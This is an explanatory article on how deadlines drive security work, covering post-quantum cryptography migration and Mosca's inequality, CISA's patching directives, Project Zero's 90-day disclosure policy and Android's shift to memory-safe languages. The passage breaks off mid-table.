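California could order unsafe hospital buildings out of use, but nobody wanted to close a hospital. Patients would have lost their beds immediately, while the earthquake might not have come for decades. Replacing a hospital building also takes years and a great deal of money, whereas website owners could get a new certificate in an hour or so. Each extension was therefore easy to justify, but it gave hospitals a reason to expect another.

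Smaller penalties that officials are willing to use probably do more than a closure order that no one expects them to sign. Chrome, for example, began enforcing the retirement of SHA-1 by showing a yellow warning triangle.

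## Choose dates when the threat's arrival is unknown, as with quantum computers

By late 2026, governments and companies preparing for quantum computers had mostly set dates between 2029 and 2035 for replacing their encryption. In the first week of December, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use without using a quantum computer. Several large organizations soon moved their dates earlier, some by years.

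### What a quantum computer would break

AES, the usual method for scrambling data, needs both sides to hold the same secret key. A quantum computer would help an attacker only modestly against AES, and a longer key makes up the difference. But two computers that have never been in contact must first agree on that key. They do this with public-key cryptography, in which each side publishes one key and keeps a related one private. Almost all public-key cryptography relies on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break both.

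An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who recovers the primes can work out the private key, which ordinary computers can't do when the product has 600 digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do it. To factor 15 by Shor's method:

1. Choose a smaller number, say 7, and divide each of its powers by 15. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the cycle has four steps.
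2. Halve the length of the cycle and raise 7 to that power, which gives 7² = 49.
3. Take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and for 50 and 15 it is 5.

The cycle for a 600-digit product is far too long for an ordinary computer to measure, but a quantum computer could measure it quickly. A similar calculation breaks elliptic-curve cryptography.

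Web connections use public-key cryptography for key exchange, in which the two computers agree on a shared secret, and for signatures, which prove who is at the other end. An eavesdropper who records a connection today stores the public part of the key exchange along with the encrypted data. In 2040 the eavesdropper could use a quantum computer to recover the shared secret from the public part and read everything. Security people call this "harvest now, decrypt later". To forge a signature, however, an attacker needs a quantum computer while somebody is still checking those signatures. An organization therefore needs to replace its key exchange years before the machine exists, but can replace its signatures shortly before.

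The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that no known quantum method solves efficiently. NIST published the first standards for it in August 2024.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this reasoning into a rule, which Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, states as follows. An organization has to act now if

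X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years its data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the change will take, and Z is the number of years until the machine exists. The last data to leave under the old encryption goes out in year Y and must stay secret until year X + Y. If the machine arrives before then, somebody can read it too soon.

The table shows this calculation for three arrival dates, counting from the end of 2026. The secrecy periods are in line with Shaw's examples. The times for the change are illustrative, except in the last row, which is based on the NSA's statement that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

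| Organization | X | Y | Machine at end of 2030 (Z = 4) | End of 2035 (Z = 9) | End of 2040 (Z = 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 4 | 1 | 1 year late | 4 years to spare | 9 years to spare |
| Bank | 5 | 5 | 6 years late | 1 year late | 4 years to spare |
| Hospital | 20 | 5 | 21 years late | 16 years late | 11 years late |
| National identity register | 50 | 8 | 54 years late | 49 years late | 44 years late |
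| Classified networks, signatures only | 0 | 20 | 16 years late | 11 years late | 6 years late |

For an organization that handles secrets, "years late" is the number of years of traffic that an eavesdropper could read while it was still sensitive. If the quantum computer arrives in 2040, the hospital's exposed traffic starts with records it sent in 2020. It can't protect those records now, but each year it cuts from the time the change takes will protect a year of future traffic.

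The hospital and the identity register are late on all three dates, so they can decide without a forecast of when a quantum computer will arrive. The forecast matters to the bank, but it matters to the shop only if the computer arrives very early.

Forecasts vary widely. Shaw cites a 2025 survey in which 26 experts put the chance of such a machine at 28 to 49 percent within ten years and 51 to 70 percent within fifteen. Shaw's curves fitted to those answers imply roughly 8 to 22 percent within five years. In their August study, Grover and colleagues estimate that the risk to RSA will pass 50 percent between 2029 and 2032, depending on the scenario. They assume that quantum hardware and AI-assisted software will both improve exponentially, and, as noted earlier, they have ties to a company that sells the remedy. The survey is the safer guide, though the hospital would be late even by its lower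 figures.

US federal agencies hold a lot of data that must stay secret for years, and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that they were lagging in the transition to post-quantum encryption. GAO warned that sensitive data could be decrypted later (Geller, 2026, *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*).

### What a year of delay costs

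Mosca's inequality gives only a yes or a no, so a manager can't use it to decide whether to replace the encryption on a database before or after fixing an ordinary flaw in it. Shaw's October study measures both jobs in dollars per year.

For ordinary theft, the yearly cost of delay is the chance of a theft that year times the loss. For the quantum threat it is

The expected loss from each year's delay in replacing encryption that a quantum computer could break is the value of that year's new data, multiplied by the share an eavesdropper can record and by the chance that such a computer arrives while the data is still secret and before an ordinary thief has taken it.

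Suppose an identity agency sends $1 million worth of sensitive records over a network each year, and an eavesdropper could record 90 percent of them. The records must stay secret for 50 years, and the last probability in the formula is 89 percent. Each year of delay then costs 1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.89, or about $801,000. If the yearly chance of ordinary theft is 1 percent, putting off ordinary repairs costs $10,000 a year. Shaw gets nearly the same amounts for the enrolment records in MOSIP, a national identity system. Adding the quantum cost moves those records from sixth place to first among MOSIP's nine kinds of data.

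For a banking system, whose records must stay secret for 5 to 15 years, the quantum cost changed no rankings. A bank can probably treat the switch as part of its ordinary security work.

The study also recommends that a single team start with the job that has the highest yearly cost of delay per year of work. Suppose changing the encryption would take two years and each year of delay costs $800,000, while fixing another weakness would take six months and each year of delay costs $500,000. The team should fix the other weakness first, because that order costs $2.25 million in total, compared with $2.85 million for the reverse. A company that gives its quantum project a separate, later place in the queue can lose money without noticing.

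These amounts depend on generous assumptions. Shaw took the inputs from public documentation, and no organization supplied data. The model treats data as worthless the day its secrecy period ends. An earlier draft overstated the loss for two kinds of data about tenfold. At a discount rate of 5 percent or more, the enrolment records no longer rank first. The value of the data and how fast it turns over account for 73 to 91 percent of the uncertainty in the quantum cost, while the quantum computer's arrival date accounts for only 3 to 17 percent. An organization would therefore learn more about its cost from an inventory of its own data than from another forecast of when quantum computers will arrive.

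### How the authorities chose their dates

| Who chose | Date | What has to be finished |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | 1 January 2027 | New equipment for national security systems has to use the new methods |
| NSA | 2035 | All national security systems |
| NIST (proposed) | After 2030 and after 2035 | Deprecate the old methods, then disallow them |
| US executive order, June 2026 | End of 2030, end of 2031, 2035 | Key exchange in the most important federal systems, signatures in the same systems, then everything else |
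| UK | 2028, 2031, 2035 | A full inventory, the most important systems, then all systems |
| European Union | End of 2026, end of 2030, 2035 | A start everywhere, high-risk uses, then as many of the rest as feasible |
| Google | 2029 | Its own systems |

When the NSA announced its 2035 target in 2022, a NIST mathematician said it fitted a presidential memo, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its dates in March 2025 and wanted an orderly, unrushed change. The EU's roadmap of June 2025 sorted uses by risk. All three plans start from how long the work should take, which is Y in Mosca's inequality.

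Google based the date it announced in March 2026 more on Z, citing progress in quantum hardware and lower estimates of how large a machine would have to be. In September, Soroko (2026) discussed the consequences for certificate issuers in *Google's PQC roadmap puts traditional digital certificates under pressure*.

The experts Shaw cites give a code-breaking quantum computer a 28 to 49 percent chance of existing by about 2035, so nobody should treat 2035 as the last safe day. The date reflects when governments thought they could finish the repairs. The executive order described in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) at least puts the work in a sensible sequence, with key exchange a year before signatures, because eavesdroppers can already record traffic to decrypt later.

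Organizers can set firm dates for an inventory of vulnerable systems and for a ban on buying equipment that won't support the new encryption methods, even if they can't estimate when a quantum computer will be able to break the old ones. Both steps are worth taking whether that machine arrives in 2030 or 2050, and the inventory is the only way to get a decent estimate of how long the migration will take.

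### Key exchange has moved, signatures have barely started

More than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare already uses post-quantum key exchange. This is the easy part of the job, because browser makers and a few large network companies could switch it on at both ends, usually without website owners doing anything. Browsers still use the old method with servers that don't support the new one. Grover and colleagues say that remote logins, the internet's directory of names and software signing are much harder to change, partly because some of their keys last for a decade or more.

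The web has barely started moving to post-quantum signatures. In December 2026, browser makers and certificate issuers were still testing post-quantum certificates, which Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) promises for "very early next year".

One reason is the size of the signatures. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, and the smallest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature takes 2,420. A new web connection typically carries about five signatures, so the total would grow from 320 bytes to about 12,000. Browser makers have responded with a new kind of certificate, the Merkle Tree Certificate. An issuer signs a large batch of certificates once, and each website sends a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch.

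### December 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on some of the mathematics behind the new standards. The attack would need a quantum computer and, against those standards, far more calculation than earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, recommended continuing the change to the new standards. It also advised combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them, and building systems so that any one method is easy to replace. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that on 2 December the UK's cyber agency was still telling organizations to keep to their existing timelines.

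Later that day three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA called for the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their change and suggested larger versions of the old methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that could not yet move. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies were also urging speed by the next day. Eight companies backed the US guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which asked everyone to move "as soon as possible" and gave no date.

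On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. These do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The two companies brought forward the change of their own systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027" and will finish their critical systems earlier. They named no methods and are withholding how they found the weaknesses.

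Outsiders have tried to work out which methods are weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the evidence. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had described one of them, P-256, as broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Prince, whose company had been briefed, advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

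The NSA may also limit further research. According to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the agency is considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at any significant finding. The report's sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such work at the agency's request.

In Mosca's inequality, Z now has to be the number of years until anyone can break the encryption by any method. Most plans had counted only the years until a quantum computer could do it.

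### What a sudden change of date does

On 3 December Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would reject any website certificate that depended on an issuer's P-256 key. Websites had 102 days' notice, compared with more than two years when Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates.

Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that about 23 percent of unexpired certificates depend on such a key (Google says 25 percent). Because certificate lifetimes are now shorter, nearly all of these certificates will expire before the date, so most website owners will get a new one without noticing.

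Eight of the 43 issuers that Chrome trusts have to do the work, and how hard it is depends on which certificates each already had. DigiCert has 53 elliptic-curve signing certificates with larger keys that it can use instead. Google's issuer, which accounts for about two thirds of the affected certificates, has none, and it has to prepare replacements during the weeks when many companies forbid changes to their systems.

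Hurst founded that issuer and defends its original choice of P-256. Everyone expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and the larger P-384 at about the same time, so the larger curve seemed to add no protection, while P-256 made websites faster. If the new attack is mathematical, however, a larger curve may take longer to break. People who had planned sensibly for a quantum computer had therefore left out protection they now needed.

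Owners of physical equipment have a more expensive problem. Suppose a company bought 1,000 network devices in 2025 for $2,000 each and expected them to last until a 2035 deadline. If the deadline moves to 2030 and the devices can't accept new methods, the company loses half their useful life, worth $1 million. If it had bought devices that could accept new methods, it would need only a software update and some testing. Otto concludes that the real measure of readiness is now the ability to swap methods quickly.

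Rushing also leaves less time for testing, which GAO had expected to take over a year in Y2K. Soghoian fears a Y2K-style upgrade without the years of planning, which would cost more and could take important systems down during the work. The secrecy makes this worse because, as in the laboratory games, people may cope worse with not knowing how much to do than with not knowing the date. An organization that can't find out which methods are weak may try to replace everything at once, or wait for somebody to tell it.

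Anthropic and OpenAI may have been able to cut years from their plans because the old dates depended more on priorities than on the amount of work. Both are young companies that control most of their own systems, so a hospital or a power company may not be able to do the same.

Bringing a date forward at least rewards people who started early, whereas California's extensions rewarded hospitals that waited. But people can prepare for an earlier date only if they know what might cause it. An authority could publish the events that would move each deadline, such as a quantum computer reaching a stated size or a new attack cutting the cost of breaking P-256 below a stated amount. The falling price of a SHA-1 collision played a similar role in 2015.

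In its statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the change, starting with high-risk and critical systems. According to Soghoian, NIST will soon publish a faster timeline for retiring the old methods. Until it does, most organizations outside the national security networks have not been given a deadline.

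## Put a clock on each flaw

Replacing encryption is an enormous job, but it has an end. Ordinary software flaws keep arriving, so no single deadline can cover them all. Governments and security researchers have therefore started giving each flaw its own deadline. A government can order its agencies to install a patch within a certain number of days. A researcher who finds a flaw can press the software's maker to write a patch by telling it that the details will be published after a set time, usually 90 days, whether or not the patch exists.

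### A list of flaws that attackers have used

In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every flaw on it. The order, *BOD 22-01*, is a binding operational directive, which these agencies must obey by law. A flaw qualifies for the catalog if it has an official identification number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, usually a patch. CISA adds a qualifying flaw within 24 hours of getting the evidence.

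Agencies had two weeks to fix most flaws and six months to fix those numbered before 2021. According to The Register, they typically got 21 days in practice. CISA gave no waivers. An agency that could not patch a system in time had to remove it from the network or isolate it.

The catalog replaced an endless job with a list that an agency could finish, until CISA added another flaw. Agencies had been ranking flaws by a severity score, which measures how much damage a flaw could do but not whether attackers are using it. CISA found that attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of the roughly 160,000 flaws known at the time, or at most 6,400. An agency can also tell when it has fixed a flaw on the list, because a scanner can check whether the patch is in place.

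Its weakness is that a flaw is added only after somebody has been attacked through it. Of the flaws that attackers used, 42 percent were used on the day they became public, half within two days and three quarters within 28. Even an agency that meets every two-week deadline will often be too late to stop the first attack, so the deadline mainly protects it against later ones.

### Four questions and a table

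CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced the old order on 10 June, a week after an executive order on AI. CISA expected attackers' use of AI to shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. It wanted agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws faster, and to make room for this by putting off the least dangerous. For each flaw on each system, an agency now has to answer four questions:

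- Is the flaw in the catalog?
- Is the system publicly exposed, meaning that strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does the attack give total control of the software, or reveal everything on the system?

CISA publishes the answers for every numbered flaw, except the answer on exposure, which depends on how each agency has set up its systems. The order therefore also requires agencies to identify and tag every exposed system, much as they had to draw up inventories for Y2K.

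CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of the four answers, which reduce to a few rules.

| Number of "yes" answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| One | 60 days, or 14 if it is the catalog, or the next upgrade if it is total control |
| None | The system's next major upgrade or rebuild |

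Some of the three-day cases also require a search for intruders, because a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. This applies when the flaw is in the catalog and gives total control, and either the system is exposed or the attack can be automated. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA recommends that staff start within two hours of the flaw's entry in the catalog and report what they found within 72 hours. It also recommends copying the contents of the computer's memory before patching, since they disappear when the machine is switched off.

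To see how the rules work, take an invented parks agency with three flaws:

1. The agency takes campsite bookings on a public website. A researcher finds that a specially written request gives control of the server, and a program could send that request to thousands of similar sites. Nobody has done so yet.
2. The payroll program runs on the agency's internal network. Criminals have used a flaw in it elsewhere to read some of the records, but only after tricking an employee into opening a file.
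3. A stock program in the warehouse, also internal, has a flaw that would let someone who is already logged in take it over through a long series of manual steps. There is no sign that anyone has tried.

| System | In the catalog | Exposed | Automated | Total control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking website | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| Payroll program | Yes | No | No | No | 14 days |
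| Stock program | No | No | No | Yes | Next upgrade |

The stock program's upgrade may be years away, although its flaw gives an attacker total control and the payroll flaw doesn't. To exploit the stock program's flaw, an attacker would first have to get onto the agency's network and then do the work by hand.

The deadline changes when the answers change. If the agency takes the booking website off the public internet, only two answers are still "yes" and the deadline moves from three days to 60. If criminals then use the flaw anywhere in the world, it enters the catalog. The deadline returns to three days and the agency must look for intruders, even though the site is still off the public internet.

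Tenable, a company that sells tools for managing flaws, calculated that taking a system off the public internet can move 76.7 percent of its flaws to longer deadlines. This is a workaround, but the order is right to reward it because it protects the system against both known and undiscovered flaws.

Old flaws can get short deadlines too. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that a 2019 flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, was among the August entries and got a three-day deadline. A 2015 flaw useful only to an attacker already on the machine got two weeks.

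### Did the deadlines speed up repairs?

In 2023 CISA reported that the share of catalogued flaws left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent at federal agencies. It had fallen by 31 percent at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but did not have to obey the order. Both groups could read the catalog, so the difference is probably the best evidence that the order itself had an effect. But CISA was judging its own program, and federal agencies may have had more neglected flaws to fix.

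Bitsight (2024), a company that rates other companies' security, found that organizations fixed half of catalogued flaws within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Some of that difference would exist without a catalog, because people hurry to fix a flaw when they hear that criminals are using it. The Register reports from the same research that federal agencies were 56 percent more likely than private organizations to meet CISA's deadlines. Overall, organizations missed about 60 percent of the deadlines, though most were not required to meet them.

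The results then got worse. Verizon, a telecommunications company, publishes a yearly study of security breaches, and the 2026 edition covered more than 13,000 organizations. The first three rows below come from CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The rest come from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* by Abbasi (2026), who works for Qualys, a company that supplied Verizon with repair records.

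| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogued flaws the median organization had to fix | 11 | 16 |
| Share of catalogued flaws fully fixed | 38 percent | 26 percent |
| Median time to fix one fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Copies of catalogued flaws on customers' systems | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Share of copies still open after 28 days | 27 percent | 35 percent |

Organizations don't seem to have been trying less hard. The share of flaws they fixed fell from 38 to 26 percent, but the median number they faced rose from 11 to 16, so a typical organization fixed about four both times. (This is rough, since it applies an overall share to a median.) The Qualys figures imply that customers closed about 216 million copies of flaws within 28 days in 2024 and 343 million in 2025. That is an increase of 59 percent, but the total number of copies grew by 78 percent.

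The typical copy was still closed in nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is probably longer because it measures how long an organization took to fix its last copy, which is the one that counts in a weakest-link problem.

Abbasi concludes that no amount of extra staff will close the gap and that patching has to become largely automatic. Qualys sells products for this, but the figures suggest that shorter deadlines alone would not have helped. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. The backlogs those searches have since produced add to a problem organizations already had.

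An organization that can't fix more flaws can still fix the most urgent ones first. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA tried the new rules on one large agency's flaws. Only 1 percent needed fixing within three days, and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. At those rates, an agency with 50,000 open flaws would have 500 to fix within three days, 19,500 to fix within 14 or 60 days, and 30,000 that could wait.

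### Is three days realistic?

Agencies have to meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after the order, so there are no results yet. Chris Butera, the CISA official in charge of the order, told reporters that CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because agencies could manage three days (quoted in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*). Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can do it, and expects three-day deadlines to be common. Butera's evidence comes from a single agency. The share of urgent flaws will also rise if AI makes more attacks easy to automate.

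CISA has already set a tight deadline in an emergency. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* on an order to address flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also notes that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using before CISA has added them to the catalog. These may be the most dangerous flaws, and a deadline for installing patches can do little about them.

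Less time to install a patch also means less time to test it, and a bad update can do more damage than an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, though it was a routine update and not a patch for a flaw. Under the 2021 order, CISA would withdraw a flaw from the catalog if the patch caused worse trouble than the flaw, and restore it once the vendor had corrected the patch. But somebody has to install the bad patch before the trouble shows up. An agency can limit the damage by patching a few machines on the first day and the rest on the second and third, if it has automated the work.

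Agencies that missed a deadline under the old order faced no penalty and only had to report their progress, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. One agency missed the deadline for fixing a flaw in Adobe's ColdFusion software by more than three months, and attackers used the flaw to break in.

The federal IPv6 targets carried no penalty either, and agencies seem to have largely ignored them. The catalog did better, probably because each repair was small, a patch already existed and no agency had to wait for anyone else. CISA could also check much of the work through its scans and a shared dashboard, so an agency couldn't easily report progress it hadn't made.

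FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for government use, will revoke the certification of any provider that is not following its matching rules after 7 March 2027. It had planned to give providers until January 2028 but moved the date up because of CISA's order. FedRAMP is well placed to enforce these rules because a provider without certification loses federal customers. It also tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't, which is a sensible default when AI is making automation easier.

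### The finder's deadline

A government order to install a patch is useless until the patch exists. A researcher who reports a flaw privately may wait a long time for one, because a company has little reason to hurry when it knows its customers can't see the problem. Publishing the flaw at once would force the company to act but would also show attackers how to exploit it. Giving the company 90 days before publishing is a compromise, and anyone who finds a flaw can set that deadline without legal authority.

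Google's Project Zero, which has looked for flaws in software from Google and other companies since 2014, did most to make 90 days the usual deadline. (CERT/CC allows 45.) Under the rules Project Zero adopted in 2021, a flaw reported on 1 March must have a patch by 30 May. If the company releases one on 10 May, the team publishes the technical details on 9 June, which gives users 30 days to install it. If there is no patch by 30 May, the team publishes the details then, unless the company can finish within another 14 days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets only seven days.

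The extra 14 days came out of a dispute with Microsoft. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk, and Google added the extension the following month. The episode probably also made the deadline more effective, because companies could see that Google would keep to it even when a short delay looked reasonable.

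In 2022, Project Zero published figures on the 376 flaws it had reported under the standard deadline from 2019 to 2021. Companies had fixed 351 of them, or 93 percent. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. That year, 14 percent of flaws needed some of the extension after the deadline, and only one overran it. Over the whole period, Linux developers took 25 days on average, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Oracle took 109, but on only seven flaws.

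The team warned that companies may treat its reports as a special case because they know it will publish. A less well-known researcher who reported the same flaw with the same 90-day deadline might get a slower response. The figures also cover only the time until the patch comes out, not until users install it.

Most later changes to the policy have tried to address that gap. For a year from January 2020 the team normally waited the full 90 days before publishing, even if the patch came early, and in 2021 it switched to publishing 30 days after the patch. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces each report within a week, naming the company, the product and the date the deadline expires but giving no technical details. The announcement is meant for companies that build someone else's code into their own products, such as phone makers, which often took months to pass a patch on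 to their customers.

### When a hint is enough

The 2025 trial depends on the assumption that naming a product barely helps attackers. That was reasonable when finding a flaw took an expert weeks. An attacker can now leave a capable AI system searching the named product, knowing that it has a flaw and that there may be no patch for three months.

The 30 days after the patch are less safe too. A patch gives clues to the flaw, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one. Skilled people have long done this by hand, and AI makes it faster and cheaper. In Verizon's data, the median organization took 43 days to fully fix a catalogued flaw, so it would still have almost two weeks to go when the 30 days ended. Keeping the details secret for longer would help little if attackers can work them out from the patch.

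AI also weakens the case for giving companies as long as 90 days to fix a flaw. The window is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, and that becomes less likely as more people run the same kinds of search on the same software. This is a reason to shorten the window, but the people who write patches are receiving more reports than before. A small team that can fix five flaws a week can fix about 64 in 90 days. If somebody's AI system sends it 200 reports in one day, about 136 will still be unpatched at the deadline, and the finder must either publish details that attackers could use or back down.

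A finder in that position could report the worst flaws first, send the rest at a pace the team can manage, or send a tested patch with each report. Any of these would be better than starting 200 deadlines at once, particularly when the team is a few tired volunteers.

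## Change new code first, as in the move to memory-safe languages

Deadlines for fixing known flaws don't stop programmers from adding new ones. In August 2026 CISA reviewed two years of flaws and found that the same few mistakes kept recurring. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5 percent of the entries in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws belong to types that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019.

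One of those types, the memory error, mostly disappears when programmers use a memory-safe language. Around 2019, although no regulator had set a deadline, Google began to write more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in such languages. It left most of the old code alone. Serious memory flaws reported in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to about 36 in 2024.

### How a nine-letter name breaks a program

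Here are three lines of a program in C, a language from the 1970s that still runs much of the world's basic software:

```c
char name[8];
int  is_admin = 0;
strcpy(name, typed);
```

The first line sets aside room for eight characters. The second records that the user is not an administrator, and the third copies whatever the user typed into the space for the name. Suppose the computer has stored `is_admin` right after the name. If the user types nine letters, the ninth is written into `is_admin`, which is then no longer zero, so the program treats the user as an administrator. C doesn't check whether the name fits. Careful programmers check it themselves, but they have to remember every time.

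The same mistake can occur when a program reads memory. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, let a stranger send a short message, claim that it was long, and get back the message plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. Another common error, called use-after-free, occurs when one part of a program gives up a piece of memory, a second part stores something else there, and the first part keeps using the old address.

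Rust, a newer language for the same low-level work, deals with both kinds of error. A list in Rust stores its own length, and the program stops if it tries to go past the end, which is much better than a break-in. To prevent use-after-free, Rust gives each piece of data a single owner. The compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, rejects any code that could use the data after its owner has released it. Java and Kotlin, the other safe languages in Android, keep data in memory until nothing refers to it, which is simpler for the programmer but too slow and bulky for the lowest layers of a phone.

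Some jobs, such as controlling hardware, involve steps that no compiler can check. Rust lets programmers put those steps in blocks marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in these blocks, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

### Where the 70 percent comes from

Advocates of memory-safe languages often say that memory errors cause about 70 percent of vulnerabilities. The number comes from companies that counted flaws in their own products. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI technology overview* (2025) reproduces a chart of Microsoft's count, which covers the flaws the company patched each year from 2006 to 2018. OpenSSF's *Announcing the Release of “The Memory Safety Continuum”* notes that Google has given a similar share for its own flaws. In Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, the 70 percent covers only high-severity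 flaws, according to wrocpp's *C++ Safety State of the Union* (2026), an essay from a group of C++ programmers in Wrocław.

The figure is therefore a share of flaws, not of break-ins, in large programs written mostly in C and C++. A company that runs a web shop in PHP can learn very little from it about its own code, where the usual dangers are different. But the shop still depends on C code written by others. In 2024 CISA found that about half of the critical open-source projects it studied contained code in unsafe languages, and MeriTalk reports that some of the others relied on components that contained such code.

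Memory errors also tend to be more severe than other flaws. In 2022 they made up 36 percent of the flaws in Android's security bulletins, but 86 percent of the critical ones and 89 percent of those that an attacker could exploit remotely, according to Google (2022). A mistake in a permission check usually exposes one thing, such as a contact list, while an attacker who can write to a program's memory can often make the program do anything it is allowed to do.

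### Android changes what it writes next

Google wanted programmers to write new Android components in Java, Kotlin or Rust, and never planned to convert all of the existing code. It focused on letting the new code and the old C++ call each other safely. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was in a memory-safe language. By 2025, Google's own Android programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted lines.

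Memory errors accounted for 76 percent of the flaws in Android's bulletins in 2019 and still more than 70 percent in 2021. By 2022 their share had fallen to 36 percent, and the count had dropped to 85 flaws. The count rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many flaws of all kinds, but the share kept falling. The bulletins had listed 27 memory flaws by September 2024, and Google (2024) projected 36 for the full year, or 24 percent of the total. In 2025 the share fell below 20 percent for the first time.

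Memory-safety flaws fell as a share of all flaws partly because other flaws increased. Google's figures imply about 70 other flaws in 2019 and about 150 in 2022. The number of memory-safety flaws is better evidence, and it fell by five sixths.

Google was also improving its C++ over the same years, with better testing tools and a more defensive way of allocating memory. Google argues that other projects using those tools saw no comparable change, so the move to memory-safe languages must be the main cause. Rust's record supports this. By November 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory flaw, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if the true rate is five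 times higher, Rust would have about a thousand times fewer flaws per line.

The one near miss was in an "unsafe" part of a program that reads images. Android's defensive memory system leaves empty gaps around large pieces of data, so the error would have caused a crash instead of letting an attacker in. Google is working with phone makers to make that system mandatory.

### A projection from a half-life

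Google leaves old code in place because it believes that flaws in unchanged code thin out as people find and fix them. If a flaw lasts L years on average, and nobody adds any new ones, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−t/L)

where N₀ is the number at the start. Half of them are gone after 0.693 × L years. Google's simulation uses an average of 2.5 years, so the half-life is about 1.7 years. After five years, one flaw in 7.4 remains. Alexopoulos and colleagues, who measured lifetimes in open-source projects in 2022, found slower thinning, which leaves one in 3.4 after five years and implies an average of about 4.1 years.

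Suppose a program has 1,000 memory flaws, and its programmers add new ones as fast as people remove old ones. The table shows what happens if the programmers then change how they write new code but don't rewrite any old code.

| New memory flaws from now on | After 5 years, L = 2.5 | After 10 years, L = 2.5 | After 5 years, L = 4.1 | After 10 years, L = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
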